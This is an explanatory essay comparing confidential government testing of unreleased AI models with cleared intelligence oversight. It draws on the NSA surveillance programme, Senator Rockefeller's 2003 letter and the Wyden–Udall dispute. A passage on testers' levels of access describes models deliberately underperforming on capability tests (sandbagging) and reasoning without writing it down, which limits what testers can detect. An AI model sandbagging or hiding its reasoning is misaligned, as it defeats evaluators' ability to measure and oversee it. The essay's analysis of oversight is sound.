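# Government testers with confidential access to unreleased AI models, compared with cleared intelligence overseers

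## How confidential oversight works in intelligence and in AI testing

In confidential oversight, one institution checks another under a duty of secrecy. The overseer, such as a legislator, a committee, an inspector or a team that tests AI models, sees material that the public does not and accepts limits on what it may repeat. The overseen body may be an intelligence agency or a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Legislators in the United States and Britain have overseen their intelligence agencies in this way for decades, while government testing of AI is only a few years old. Much of this testing relies on pre-deployment access, meaning that testers outside the company use a model before its public release.

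A weakness of confidential oversight is that when an overseer reports no problems, outsiders cannot tell whether it looked hard and found none, saw only part of the record, or no longer wanted to find any.

### Why the work is secret

Intelligence agencies depend on informants who could be killed if exposed, and on techniques that stop working once the target knows about them. Britain's *Justice and Security Act 2013* therefore treats any information as sensitive if it might identify the agencies' sources or give details of their operational methods. American officials classify secrets by the harm a leak would do, from "damage" to national security (Confidential) up to "exceptionally grave damage" (Top Secret). The agency where the information originated chooses the level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). So an agency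 under oversight has a large say in what its overseers must keep secret.

An AI developer, by contrast, tries to keep rivals from learning how it trained an unreleased model and criminals from learning how to get past the safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a tester who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters learns both. Even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal its size and architecture. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study that Google supported, identify seven kinds of security risk in outside testing, including theft of the model and stolen login credentials.

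How much secrecy this justifies is less clear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for far more outside scrutiny but still accepts that many safety details are "legitimately confidential". Charnock and colleagues think leaks by testers are unlikely, and expect temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and similar precautions from other industries to handle most of the risk. But the harms of a leak they list include damage to a developer's reputation if worrying model behaviour became public. That damage is a reason for secrecy only from the developer's side, since everyone else wants testers in order to find such behaviour.

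### What a clearance and a nondisclosure agreement bind a person to

A clearance is official permission to see classified information, and it carries a legal duty to keep that information secret. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone who receives information from sharing it without permission. The two can overlap. Congressional staff, for example, generally need a clearance and must also sign an NDA with the government.

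Members of Congress need no security clearance, because their access comes with the office. House members and employees must swear an oath not to disclose classified information before they see any, but senators do not have to. Staff access is more tightly limited. A House member may have no more than two cleared staff in the personal office, and the Congressional Research Service notes that those two may not have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a restricted category that covers much intelligence reporting. Senators may also have two cleared aides, or three if they sit on certain committees.

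Breaching the duty of confidentiality can lead to prison. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of US law, disclosing national defence information to someone not entitled to it carries a sentence of up to ten years. Mulligan and Elsea (2023), in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, found that no defendant had ever been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified the leak. Congressional employees also risk a reprimand, loss of clearance or dismissal, and each chamber's ethics committee can investigate members. British law covers a broader range of disclosures, but the maximum sentence is two years. Under the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, a person whom the government has notified that they are covered commits an offence by disclosing, without lawful authority, any information about security or intelligence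 obtained through their work.

Breach of an ordinary commercial NDA is a civil matter, so the company can sue for damages or ask a court to stop publication, but it cannot have anyone jailed. American government testers also face criminal penalties under the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of their job. For a testing organisation, the most effective sanction is probably that the developer does not invite it back to test the next model.

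Secrecy law is the same for every legislator, and no individual can negotiate its terms. The parties to an NDA, by contrast, write their own terms and can agree to almost anything, from free publication of all results to never disclosing that the test took place. It is therefore hard to know what an NDA restricts without reading it.

### The overseers

The Senate and House created their intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after congressional investigations exposed abuses by American intelligence agencies. The executive branch usually notifies both committees of intelligence activities, including covert actions. For the most sensitive covert actions, a president may notify only the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in each chamber and the two senior members of each intelligence committee.

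Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from the two Houses of Parliament. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and each House appoints its own members. The committee may examine the spending, administration, policy and operations of the domestic security service (MI5), the foreign intelligence service (MI6) and the signals agency GCHQ, though its oversight of operational matters is restricted. Members routinely see highly classified material and, according to the committee, are subject to the Official Secrets Act.

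The American government's AI testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its site still listed assessments under the older abbreviation. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical or biological weapons, in coordination with defence and intelligence agencies. The Associated Press reported that November that the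 centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The version of the story published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a "tiny" division with no permanent leader, which had stopped publishing its research.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models in its first two years.

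### What a tester can learn at each level of access

When a tester checks whether a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the result depends heavily on what the developer lets the tester use.

If a tester has access only to the finished product and the model refuses to answer, the tester learns only that the product refuses those questions as worded. The model may still have the knowledge, because the safeguards can block an answer and a different phrasing might get round them. Charnock and colleagues add that caps on the number of queries may leave the tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

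The developer might instead supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse, and switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. The model then answers instead of refusing, and an expert can grade its answers. The tester can also compare them with the finished product's refusals to estimate how much the safeguards are holding back. Good answers show that the model has the capability, but poor answers are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because better prompts or further training might have drawn out more, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

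Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester who can read the raw text has a better chance of telling whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it deliberately underperformed. However, a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, so the absence of suspicious text does not rule out deliberate underperformance.

Internal documents and interviews with staff let the tester check the developer's claims as well as the model. The most limited form of this access is a yes-or-no assurance, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR, an independent testing organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full reports and transcripts would let the tester in the weapons example see whether the developer's own biology tests were sound, and whether its reassuring figures came from a model with the safeguards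 switched on. They would not prove that the developer had handed over everything relevant. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-step scale of assurance, on which only the top step would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two steps not yet feasible.

Specialists sort access to the model itself into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Charnock and colleagues count everything up to and including the helpful-only version and the written reasoning as black-box, because the tester still only puts text in and gets text out. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internal calculations, or the ability to train it further on chosen data. White-box access opens the internals fully and can expose dangerous abilities that questioning misses. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model as of January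 2026. Hurel and colleagues also include training data and development documents in "white-box" access, so a developer's claim to have granted it can be ambiguous.

Deep access is also of limited use if testers have too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Outside testers, including AISI, had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests, and tend to find only the obvious problems.

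### Three routes to capture

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests or adopts the outlook of the body it oversees. This can happen without bribery or even bad faith.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry can acquire regulation that suits it by giving politicians votes and resources, including campaign money and jobs. Later writers extended the idea to regulators who hope to work for the industry. For AI testers, jobs seem the most likely inducement, because developers recruit from the same small pool of specialists and pay much more than governments do. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between industry and auditing. Researchers have directly tested the effect of money in experiments with auditors.

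The legal scholar Wendy Wagner named the informational route "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). The paper describes companies that send a regulator so much technical material that the agency and public-interest groups can no longer keep up. Confidential overseers more often have too little information than too much, but they are similarly dependent because the overseen body holds the facts and they reason from whatever they receive.

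James Kwak, also a legal scholar, described the cultural route to capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He suggested that financial regulators came to favour the banks' views because they saw bankers as people like themselves, looked up to them, and knew them socially. Secrecy may well strengthen this effect, since being admitted to a briefing is a mark of status. Insider identification is the term for when overseers come to see themselves as members of the group they were meant to check.

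However an overseer comes to be captured, it is likely to defer to the body it oversees, accepting that body's account or judgment without testing it. But an overseer with no staff, no documents and only a week to work may defer because it has no alternative. A mild report is therefore weak evidence of capture until it is known what staff, documents and time the overseer had.

### Six questions about any confidential overseer

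1. Who sets the access terms, meaning the conditions on what the overseer sees, for how long, and what it may say? The British committee works under an Act of Parliament and a published memorandum agreed with the Prime Minister. AI developers typically grant non-public access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, Brundage and colleagues report.

2. What is the overseer shown? A briefing differs from the files behind it much as a finished product differs from a helpful-only model. It matters, too, whether the overseer can ask for something it was not offered.

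3. Whom may it consult? When the House intelligence committee shares secrets with a member from outside the committee, it decides whether that member may bring cleared staff or take notes. An NDA can likewise keep a tester from putting a puzzling result to an outside specialist.

4. What may it publish? Publication review is the overseen body's right to read, cut or block a report before it appears. The British Prime Minister can require cuts to the committee's reports, but under the *Justice and Security Act 2013* each report must state whether anything has gone. Nothing obliges the parties to a private contract to include such a notice.

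5. Who can watch its work? An overseer that uses the overseen body's computers may leave a trail there. Charnock and colleagues recommend logs of who connected and what they did, as a protection against theft. The same logs could show a developer what its testers are looking for.

6. What follows if access is refused? An overseer with a statutory access right, a power given by law to obtain information or systems without the overseen body's consent, can treat refusal as a breach of the law, subject to whatever exceptions the law contains. Under a voluntary agreement, refusal may cost a developer some bad publicity, and not even that if the terms forbid the tester to mention it.

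## Senator Rockefeller's 2003 letter: briefed on surveillance, forbidden to consult staff

On 4 October 2001, just over three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised a secret surveillance programme at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The programme let the NSA intercept calls and emails entering or leaving the United States if it had reason to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The NSA could do this without the special court order that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) ordinarily required. The programme also collected telephone and internet records in bulk, and officials kept this part secret for much longer. Bush renewed his authorisation about every 45 days until the programme ended in early 2007.

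The *New York Times* revealed the interceptions in December 2005. Until then, the only members of Congress who officially knew of them were the few the White House had agreed to tell.

### Who attended the briefings

According to the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the internal watchdogs of five agencies and departments, White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, gave the first briefing on 25 October 2001 to the two senior members of each intelligence committee: Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi from the House, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate. By January 2007 the NSA had given about 49 briefings to members and their staff. Only 17 of these took place in the four years before the newspaper story, and the other 32 or so took place in the thirteen months after it.

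Hayden needed White House approval to clear any member of Congress, though a working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General describes him as pressing from the start to keep Congress informed. By June 2002 he had added only Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, who led the Senate subcommittee on defence spending. Harry Reid, who became the Senate's Democratic leader in 2005, received one "very short briefing" that year, according to his statement in Eschaton's *Reid Statement* (2005). He thought it likely that 13 of the 15 members of the Senate intelligence committee had learned of the programme from the newspaper. Both committees received their first full briefing on 17 May 2006. By then 31 members had attended at least one session, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given*.

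Cumming (2006), in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum, recorded complaints from some of those briefed that the executive branch had forbidden them to share anything with colleagues, including other members of the intelligence committees. The Senate committee's staff directors eventually attended a briefing in March 2006, three months after the story broke, according to a timeline by the NSA Office of the Inspector General.

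The White House was just as strict with the surveillance court, clearing only the presiding judge. Officials let her read a short memorandum on the programme's legality but not keep it.

### What Rockefeller wrote

Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003. The NSA timeline shows a briefing for the committee's chair and vice chair on 29 January, so the session on 17 July was probably not his first. NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel* describes the July session as his first meeting with the "heavy hitters". He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that same day. The Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter* explains that he could not use a typist because nobody at the meeting could tell anyone else about it.

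Rockefeller wrote "to reiterate my concerns" about what they had discussed that day (UPI, 2005). In a passage reproduced by Media Matters (2006), he said he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney", and that security restrictions prevented him from consulting staff or counsel on his own. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He added that he could not settle his concerns without more information and independent legal or technical expertise.

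Rockefeller needed a technician to tell him what the NSA's equipment would collect and how many people with no link to al-Qaeda it would sweep in, and a lawyer to tell him whether a president could set aside FISA. He could put questions to the NSA, and its inspector general lists him among the members whose inquiries the agency answered. But everyone he could ask worked for the people running the programme.

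Rockefeller told Cheney that he was keeping a sealed copy of the letter as a record. Without it, he would have had only his word against the administration's in any later dispute, because he could not tell his colleagues about his doubts. The copy proved useful in December 2005, after Bush said in a radio address on the 17th that leaders in Congress had been briefed on the programme "more than a dozen times". Bush repeated the point at a press conference on 19 December, and Rockefeller released the letter that day. JURIST's *Democrats say they never approved NSA domestic spying program* (2005) quoted him alongside the president. The sealed copy had no effect on the surveillance in the 29 months before its release.

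Events inside the Justice Department suggest what a good lawyer might have found. A single official, John Yoo, had written the early opinions supporting the programme. His immediate superior was not cleared for it and learned of Yoo's work only from the press. The deputy attorney general was not cleared either, although Attorney General John Ashcroft had asked the White House to clear him. Patrick Philbin, who took over the work after Yoo left in May 2003, noticed that Yoo had left out a provision of FISA that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. The provision counted against Yoo's argument that Congress did not mean the law to bind the president in wartime. In August 2003, a month after Rockefeller's letter, Philbin told Ashcroft that the legal analysis had problems, though probably not its conclusions. He and a colleague, Jack Goldsmith, later decided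 that Yoo had also described some of the activities inaccurately.

FISA is a public law, so a Senate lawyer could also have spotted the provision missing from Yoo's opinion, but only after seeing the opinion. The White House withheld it even from the NSA's general counsel, though Cheney's lawyer read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone line. Being allowed to bring a lawyer would therefore have helped Rockefeller little unless the lawyer could also read the documents.

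### Whether the Gang of Eight rule applied

The administration had used a form of notice that Congress designed for covert action. Section 3093 of Title 50 of the US Code, which now contains the rule, defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. A president must normally report the written approval for such an action, called a finding, to both intelligence committees. If he decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential, he may tell only the Gang of Eight and any other congressional leaders he chooses. For other intelligence activities, including the collection of intelligence, he must keep the full committees "fully and currently informed".

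Cumming concluded that the surveillance looked more like collection than covert action, because the legal definition of covert action excludes activities meant mainly to acquire intelligence. Telling only the eight, he wrote, "would appear to be inconsistent with the law". He was cautious partly because he had to work from public descriptions of the programme. Mike DeWine, a Republican on the Senate committee, read the statute the same way, according to FAS's *CRS, NSA and the Question of Congressional Notification*.

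Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chairman of the House committee, accused the research service of bias and wrote that the law did not require a report to every member. But History News Network noted that if a president could already restrict notice of any intelligence activity, Congress would have had no reason to write a special rule letting him do so for covert action. Cumming's reading therefore seems better.

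Cumming found no provision in the statute that stopped committee leaders from sharing what they heard with other committee members, and none that governed access by cleared committee staff. Both committees had rules entitling every member to all papers and other material the committee received, but a spoken briefing leaves no papers to share. The ban on consulting staff seems to have depended on the White House's instructions and the members' willingness to follow them.

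Congress tightened the procedure in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010, which became law that October:

- A president who limits notice to the eight must give written reasons.
- He must tell the other members of the intelligence committees that a restricted notice exists, and give them a general description of it.
- Within 180 days he must either open the finding to all members of both committees or explain in writing why the restriction has to continue.
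- He must keep a record of which members received notice, and when.

The act also entitled the committees to be told the legal basis of an activity. The committees did not change the Gang of Eight procedure in the following year's legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

Under these rules, the other 13 senators on Rockefeller's committee would at least have known that something was being kept from them. But the amendments gave the eight no right to bring a lawyer or an engineer. The amendments also apply only to covert action, so they would not directly constrain a president who used restricted briefings for a collection programme, as Bush did.

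### The administration's case for tight limits

According to *Confrontation or Collaboration?*, the Belfer Center's guide to Congress's dealings with the intelligence agencies, the administration argued that it had briefed the Gang of Eight more than twelve times and given them the chance to voice concerns. It also argued that its duty to inform Congress was subject to "due regard" for protecting sources and methods, and that restricted notice was common practice for programmes of this kind.

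The inspectors general reported 17 briefings, which supports the first claim as far as the number goes. But the same people did not attend every session, and one of the eight, Reid, had a single short meeting in his first year as leader. Hayden told the inspectors that he did more than "flip through slides", and that sessions lasted as long as members had questions. He may well have answered everything they asked, but Rockefeller had difficulty knowing what to ask and checking the answers.

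The argument about sources and methods is stronger. A 1980 Senate report accepted that the executive might withhold sensitive details of a collection programme in "extremely rare circumstances". Cumming pointed out that this exception covered details and did not recognise a right to hide a programme's existence from the committees.

Allowing each of the four committee leaders to consult one lawyer and one engineer would have added few people to those who could leak the programme. The NSA's inspector general counted more than 500 people cleared for it by June 2002, and 3,033 by January 2007, of whom 60 were in Congress. The eight advisers would have increased the 2002 total by less than 2 per cent. Officials might reply that political staff have more reason to leak than NSA analysts do, but that would hardly justify having no advisers rather than choosing them carefully.

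The administration was largely right about common practice. Cumming acknowledged that committee leaders had over the years accepted restricted notice of activities that were not covert actions. Their acceptance did not change the statute, but it weakened Congress's position when members complained in 2005.

### Roberts's charge that Rockefeller had not objected

Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the Senate committee, responded the day after Rockefeller released the letter. He said he had "no recollection" of Rockefeller objecting at the many briefings they attended together, and remembered him voicing support, most recently two weeks earlier (The Washington Times, 2005). Roberts said Rockefeller could have come to him or other members who knew about the surveillance, or asked for committee or legislative action (Southeast Missourian, *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping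 weren't approvals*). Cheney later dismissed the letter as an attempt by Rockefeller to protect himself and said nobody in the room had objected (The Hill, *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*).

The letter is good evidence that Rockefeller raised concerns at the meeting. He wrote it to Cheney the same day and referred to concerns he had already raised. Cheney had been at the meeting and would have known if that was untrue. But Rockefeller's account to NBC News is mild; he said, "I just said I had some concerns." He did not ask Cheney to stop the programme in the letter, and it seems he did not ask at the meeting either. That fits Hayden's recollection that no member ever suggested stopping it. There is no evidence for Roberts's memory of active support beyond his own word.

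Roberts was partly right that Rockefeller had other options. Roberts was the only fellow committee member Rockefeller could safely approach, and by Roberts's account he never did. Committee action was much less realistic, because Rockefeller could not have told most of the committee what he wanted it to act on.

In February 2006, after the programme became public, Rockefeller proposed a committee investigation. He complained in a statement that the chairman had used a procedural manoeuvre to prevent a vote. The committee rejected his proposal for a review on 7 March, according to *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Reaction to Senate Intelligence Committee Action Today* (Rockefeller, 2006). Both accounts come from his own partisan press statements. Still, if he could not get an inquiry when the programme was front-page news, he probably would not have got one in 2003.

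Two months later Roberts pressed the White House to brief the whole committee before it considered Hayden's nomination to run the CIA. He said in *Senator Roberts Convinces White House to Allow Full Intelligence Committee* (2006) that all its members "needed to know the full width and breadth" of the programme. If they needed this information to question Hayden, they had probably also needed it to oversee the surveillance.

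### How officials used a briefing as consent

In March 2004 the administration turned to a congressional briefing while the programme's future was still undecided. Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, was acting attorney general and refused to certify the next renewal. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that FISA did not allow the bulk collection of internet records. On the afternoon of 10 March, the day before the authorisation expired, the White House called the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting in the Situation Room. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, told the Inspectors General that Bush had wanted congressional leaders to hear about the impasse. But nobody invited the Justice Department, so the eight heard only the White House's side of the legal dispute.

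Gonzales later testified that the consensus in the room was to continue, "at least for now". Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, then the Senate's Democratic leader, denied any such consensus, and Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear. The inspectors general had Gonzales's handwritten notes of the meeting but did not interview the members, which they considered beyond the scope of their review. Their account of what the eight said therefore comes mainly from an official who wanted the programme to continue.

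The next day Bush renewed the programme without the Justice Department's certification, and Hayden had to decide whether the NSA would carry on. He gave the agency's inspector general three reasons for going ahead without the certification: the programme was valuable, the NSA's own lawyers thought it was legal, and the members he had briefed the day before supported it, although that account of the briefing is disputed.

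FBI director Robert Mueller complained to the White House chief of staff that the Justice Department had been absent from the briefing, and about an attempt that same evening to get Ashcroft's signature in hospital. According to the later declassified version of the Inspectors General's report, he said the two events gave the "strong perception" of an "end run" around Comey. Mueller, Comey and several others considered resigning. On 19 March Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet records in bulk, though the NSA regained most of it under a court order that July. The lawyers who brought about this change had studied the programme in detail and could refuse to sign.

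The eight had no comparable power. The law required the president to inform Congress but not to get its approval, so members could not vote on the programme or formally refuse it. Rockefeller raised concerns but did not ask for the programme to stop, so officials could truthfully say that they had briefed him and that he had not told them to end it. They could say the same of a member who had stayed silent. Someone hearing this about Rockefeller in 2005 would assume that he had understood the programme and found it acceptable, although he had written to the vice president that he could not evaluate it. Independent technical staff would have given him a better basis for accepting the programme or objecting to it. An AI tester whose agreement bars it from consulting outside specialists could be in a similar position.

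Members also could not easily tell whether a briefing was complete. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee at the time of the 2004 meeting, said in 2009 that Gonzales had later assured her there were no other undisclosed intelligence activities. The inspectors general had by then reported that the programme went beyond the interceptions Bush had acknowledged. Hayden insisted that congressional leaders had been well informed throughout (HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs* reports both accounts).

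A briefing also limited what a member could say in public. Democracy Now!'s *Bush Admin To Brief Lawmakers on NSA* (2006) reported that when the administration agreed to brief the full committees in May 2006, some Republican strategists saw this as an advantage. "When they know about it, they are obligated to be quiet," a senior Republican aide said.

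## Senators Wyden and Udall: knowing of bulk phone-record collection and unable to say so

Bush's secret programme ended in 2007, but the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records continued. From 2006 the NSA obtained them under surveillance court orders based on section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, a 2001 counterterrorism law. Section 215 let the government demand business records relevant to an investigation, and the government and the court had secretly interpreted it to cover records of nearly every call in the country. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

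Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had served on the Senate intelligence committee since 2001, and Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat, joined it in 2011. They were much better placed than Rockefeller had been in 2003. The executive branch sent the intelligence committees classified reports on bulk collection in December 2009 and February 2011, and at least some of Wyden's aides knew enough to discuss the subject with intelligence officials. But the two senators were not allowed to tell anyone else. Even an amendment that Senator Ron Wyden's office (2011) published could describe the second document only as a "secret report" about collection powers that were due to expire.

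### What the senators said in public

In May 2011 the Senate was preparing to extend those powers for four years. Wyden told his colleagues on 26 May that when Americans learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He said it was "almost as if there are two Patriot Acts", and that many members of Congress had not read the one that mattered. His office published the full speech in *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011).

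Wyden accepted that agencies could hide how they collected intelligence, but not what they thought a statute allowed. Officials sometimes argued that publishing an interpretation would help adversaries. He replied that, by that logic, Congress should have kept FISA itself secret from the KGB in 1978. He and Udall proposed an amendment requiring the attorney general to publish the government's official reading of the act without describing any particular programme. It might have been impossible to do this for section 215, because anyone told that the government considered everybody's phone records "relevant" could have worked out what the NSA was collecting.

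Udall came close to disclosing the bulk collection. He warned that week of "unfettered" government access to data such as "a cellphone company's phone records", according to a press article preserved in Infowarrior's *There's a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*. An outside critic quoted in the article had correctly concluded that the secret was "some kind of bulk collection" but could not confirm it. The Justice Department referred reporters to testimony in which its top national security official had given much narrower examples, such as hotel and car-rental records.

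The Senate never voted on the amendment. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) reported that the chamber moved towards ending debate without letting Wyden offer it. He and Udall then withdrew it in return for two promises, which they described on the Senate floor (Congressional Record, *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law*, 2011). Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the intelligence committee, would hold a hearing after the recess. If that did not satisfy them, Harry Reid, the majority leader, would try to give them a vote on another bill before 30 September.

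The interpretation was still secret in March 2012, when the two senators wrote to Attorney General Eric Holder. According to Common Dreams (2012), they repeated that Americans would be "stunned" and added that the secret operation was less crucial to national security than officials maintained. The month before, a Justice Department official had told a judge that disclosing anything about the operation could cause "exceptionally grave damage", the test for Top Secret information. So the senators disputed a factual claim but could not give their evidence, and readers of the letter could not tell which operation they meant.

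### The question to James Clapper

Wyden next tried to get an official to say publicly what Wyden himself could not. He had privately asked the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, for clarification and found the reply unsatisfactory. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." When Wyden pressed him, Clapper said "Not wittingly" and acknowledged that the agency might sometimes do so inadvertently. MPR News' *Senate critic says intelligence chief contradicted himself* (2013) reports the exchange.

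Clapper could have declined to answer in open session. Wyden had sent him the question a day ahead, and later said he would not have asked it if Clapper's staff had objected, according to PolitiFact.

In a letter dated 21 June 2013, Clapper called his answer "clearly erroneous". He wrote that his staff had admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, and that he could "now openly correct it" because the programme's existence was no longer secret (The Hill's *Intelligence chief Clapper apologizes for ‘erroneous’ statement to Congress*). He said he "simply didn't think of" section 215 (quoted by Lawfare). He had a day's notice of the question, which makes this harder to believe, although people do misunderstand questions under pressure. But his office knew soon after the hearing that the answer was false, and did not correct it publicly for more than three months, until after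 the leak.

Wyden could not correct Clapper's answer either, because saying it was wrong would have disclosed the programme. The hearing therefore left the public worse informed than if Wyden had not asked the question.

### Release by a vote of the committee

The Senate had given its intelligence committee a lawful way to publish secrets over a president's objection. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee in 1976, works as follows, according to the text in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*:

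1. Any member of the committee may request a vote on disclosure, and the committee must meet to vote within five days. A majority must decide that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. If the executive branch wants the information kept secret, the committee consults the Senate's two party leaders and then notifies the president.
3. The committee may publish after five days unless the president objects personally and in writing, and certifies that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
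4. If he objects, the committee or the two leaders acting together may refer the matter to the full Senate. The Senate debates it in closed session and votes in the open. It can order publication, forbid it or leave the decision to the committee.

The president can delay publication under these rules, but he has no veto if the Senate is determined.

No member had used the provision by August 2013, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2013). Wyden and Tom Coburn, a Republican on the committee, both told the newspaper's reporter that they had not known it existed. Wyden's answer is surprising because in his 2011 speech he had recalled how a Senate committee, although the Ford administration called disclosure dangerous, exposed Project SHAMROCK, under which the NSA read Americans' telegrams.

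Wyden would probably have lost a vote. The committee had 15 members, so he and Udall needed six more votes, and Feinstein wanted to settle the question inside the committee. Losing would also have been risky, because it would have brought the phone records clearly under Section 8. That section directs the Senate's ethics committee to investigate leaks of information that the intelligence committee "has determined should not be disclosed", with penalties up to expulsion.

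Asking for a vote would still have been worthwhile. It would have made 13 colleagues take a position, though it would have lost the two senators some goodwill. It might also have led to a compromise. *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (Point of Order, 2014) identifies three stages at which the parties can settle before the full Senate has to decide. Kate Martin, who directed a civil liberties group, told the Anchorage Daily News that the power was useful as a bargaining tool, but that committee members had to make sure officials knew about it. Members could hardly do that if they did not know about the power themselves.

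An earlier case suggests how the committee treated such requests. In July 2003, the same month Rockefeller wrote to Cheney, former chairman Bob Graham asked the committee to release parts of a congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks. Roberts and Rockefeller refused in September without a committee vote. They relied on their own review and on testimony from intelligence officials, and wrote that release could harm counterterrorism work. Graham complained that Congress's own investigators had produced the material, yet the committee deferred to the executive.

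Section 8 also allows a senator to disclose the committee's secrets to other senators in a closed session of the Senate. This would not have informed the public, but it would have addressed Wyden's complaint that colleagues were voting on a law they did not understand.

### Speaking on the Senate floor

Either senator could also have described the programme in a speech on the Senate floor. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber.

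The main precedent dates from the night of 29 June 1971, when Mike Gravel, an Alaska Democrat, convened the Senate subcommittee on public buildings and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's Top Secret history of the Vietnam War. He then placed all 47 volumes in the public record. He argued that his subcommittee had jurisdiction because the war was using up money for public buildings. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither prosecutors nor courts could make Gravel, or the aide who had helped him, answer for the meeting. But the protection did not cover Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher, and a grand jury could ask the aide where the documents had come from. In 1979 the Court ruled that press releases and newsletters were not protected either.

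Wyden could therefore have named the programme on the floor without fear of prison, as long as he left it to reporters to spread the news. The Senate could still have censured him, removed him from the intelligence committee or, with a two-thirds vote, expelled him, because the clause protects members only from questioning elsewhere. Removal from the committee seems the most realistic threat, and it would have ended his access to information about what the agencies did next. Gravel had less to lose in this respect, because he had received the papers through a leak rather than a seat on an oversight committee, and section 8 did not yet exist.

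Aides also ran risks. Horton told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a leak investigation alone can make its subject unemployable in work involving classified information.

A speech might not have been enough anyway. Gravel had the documents, but if Wyden had spoken from memory, officials could have refused to confirm or deny anything he said. To match Gravel, he would have had to put a classified report into the record.

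### Influence inside the committee against a public warning

Feinstein held that the senators' concerns should be examined in the intelligence committee, where members could hear both sides and weigh civil liberties against security. There is also a good argument against letting a single legislator declassify information. If any of the 15 members could release a secret, every programme's secrecy would depend on the member most willing to publish, and the agencies would respond by telling the committee less. This argument does not apply to section 8, which requires a majority.

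In July 2013, Wyden and Udall said they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that a separate programme, the bulk collection of internet records, was effective. They said it was shut down that year. Intelligence officials said they ended it for operational and resource reasons. The senators' pressure may well have contributed, but two years of similar effort did not end the collection of phone records or make it public.

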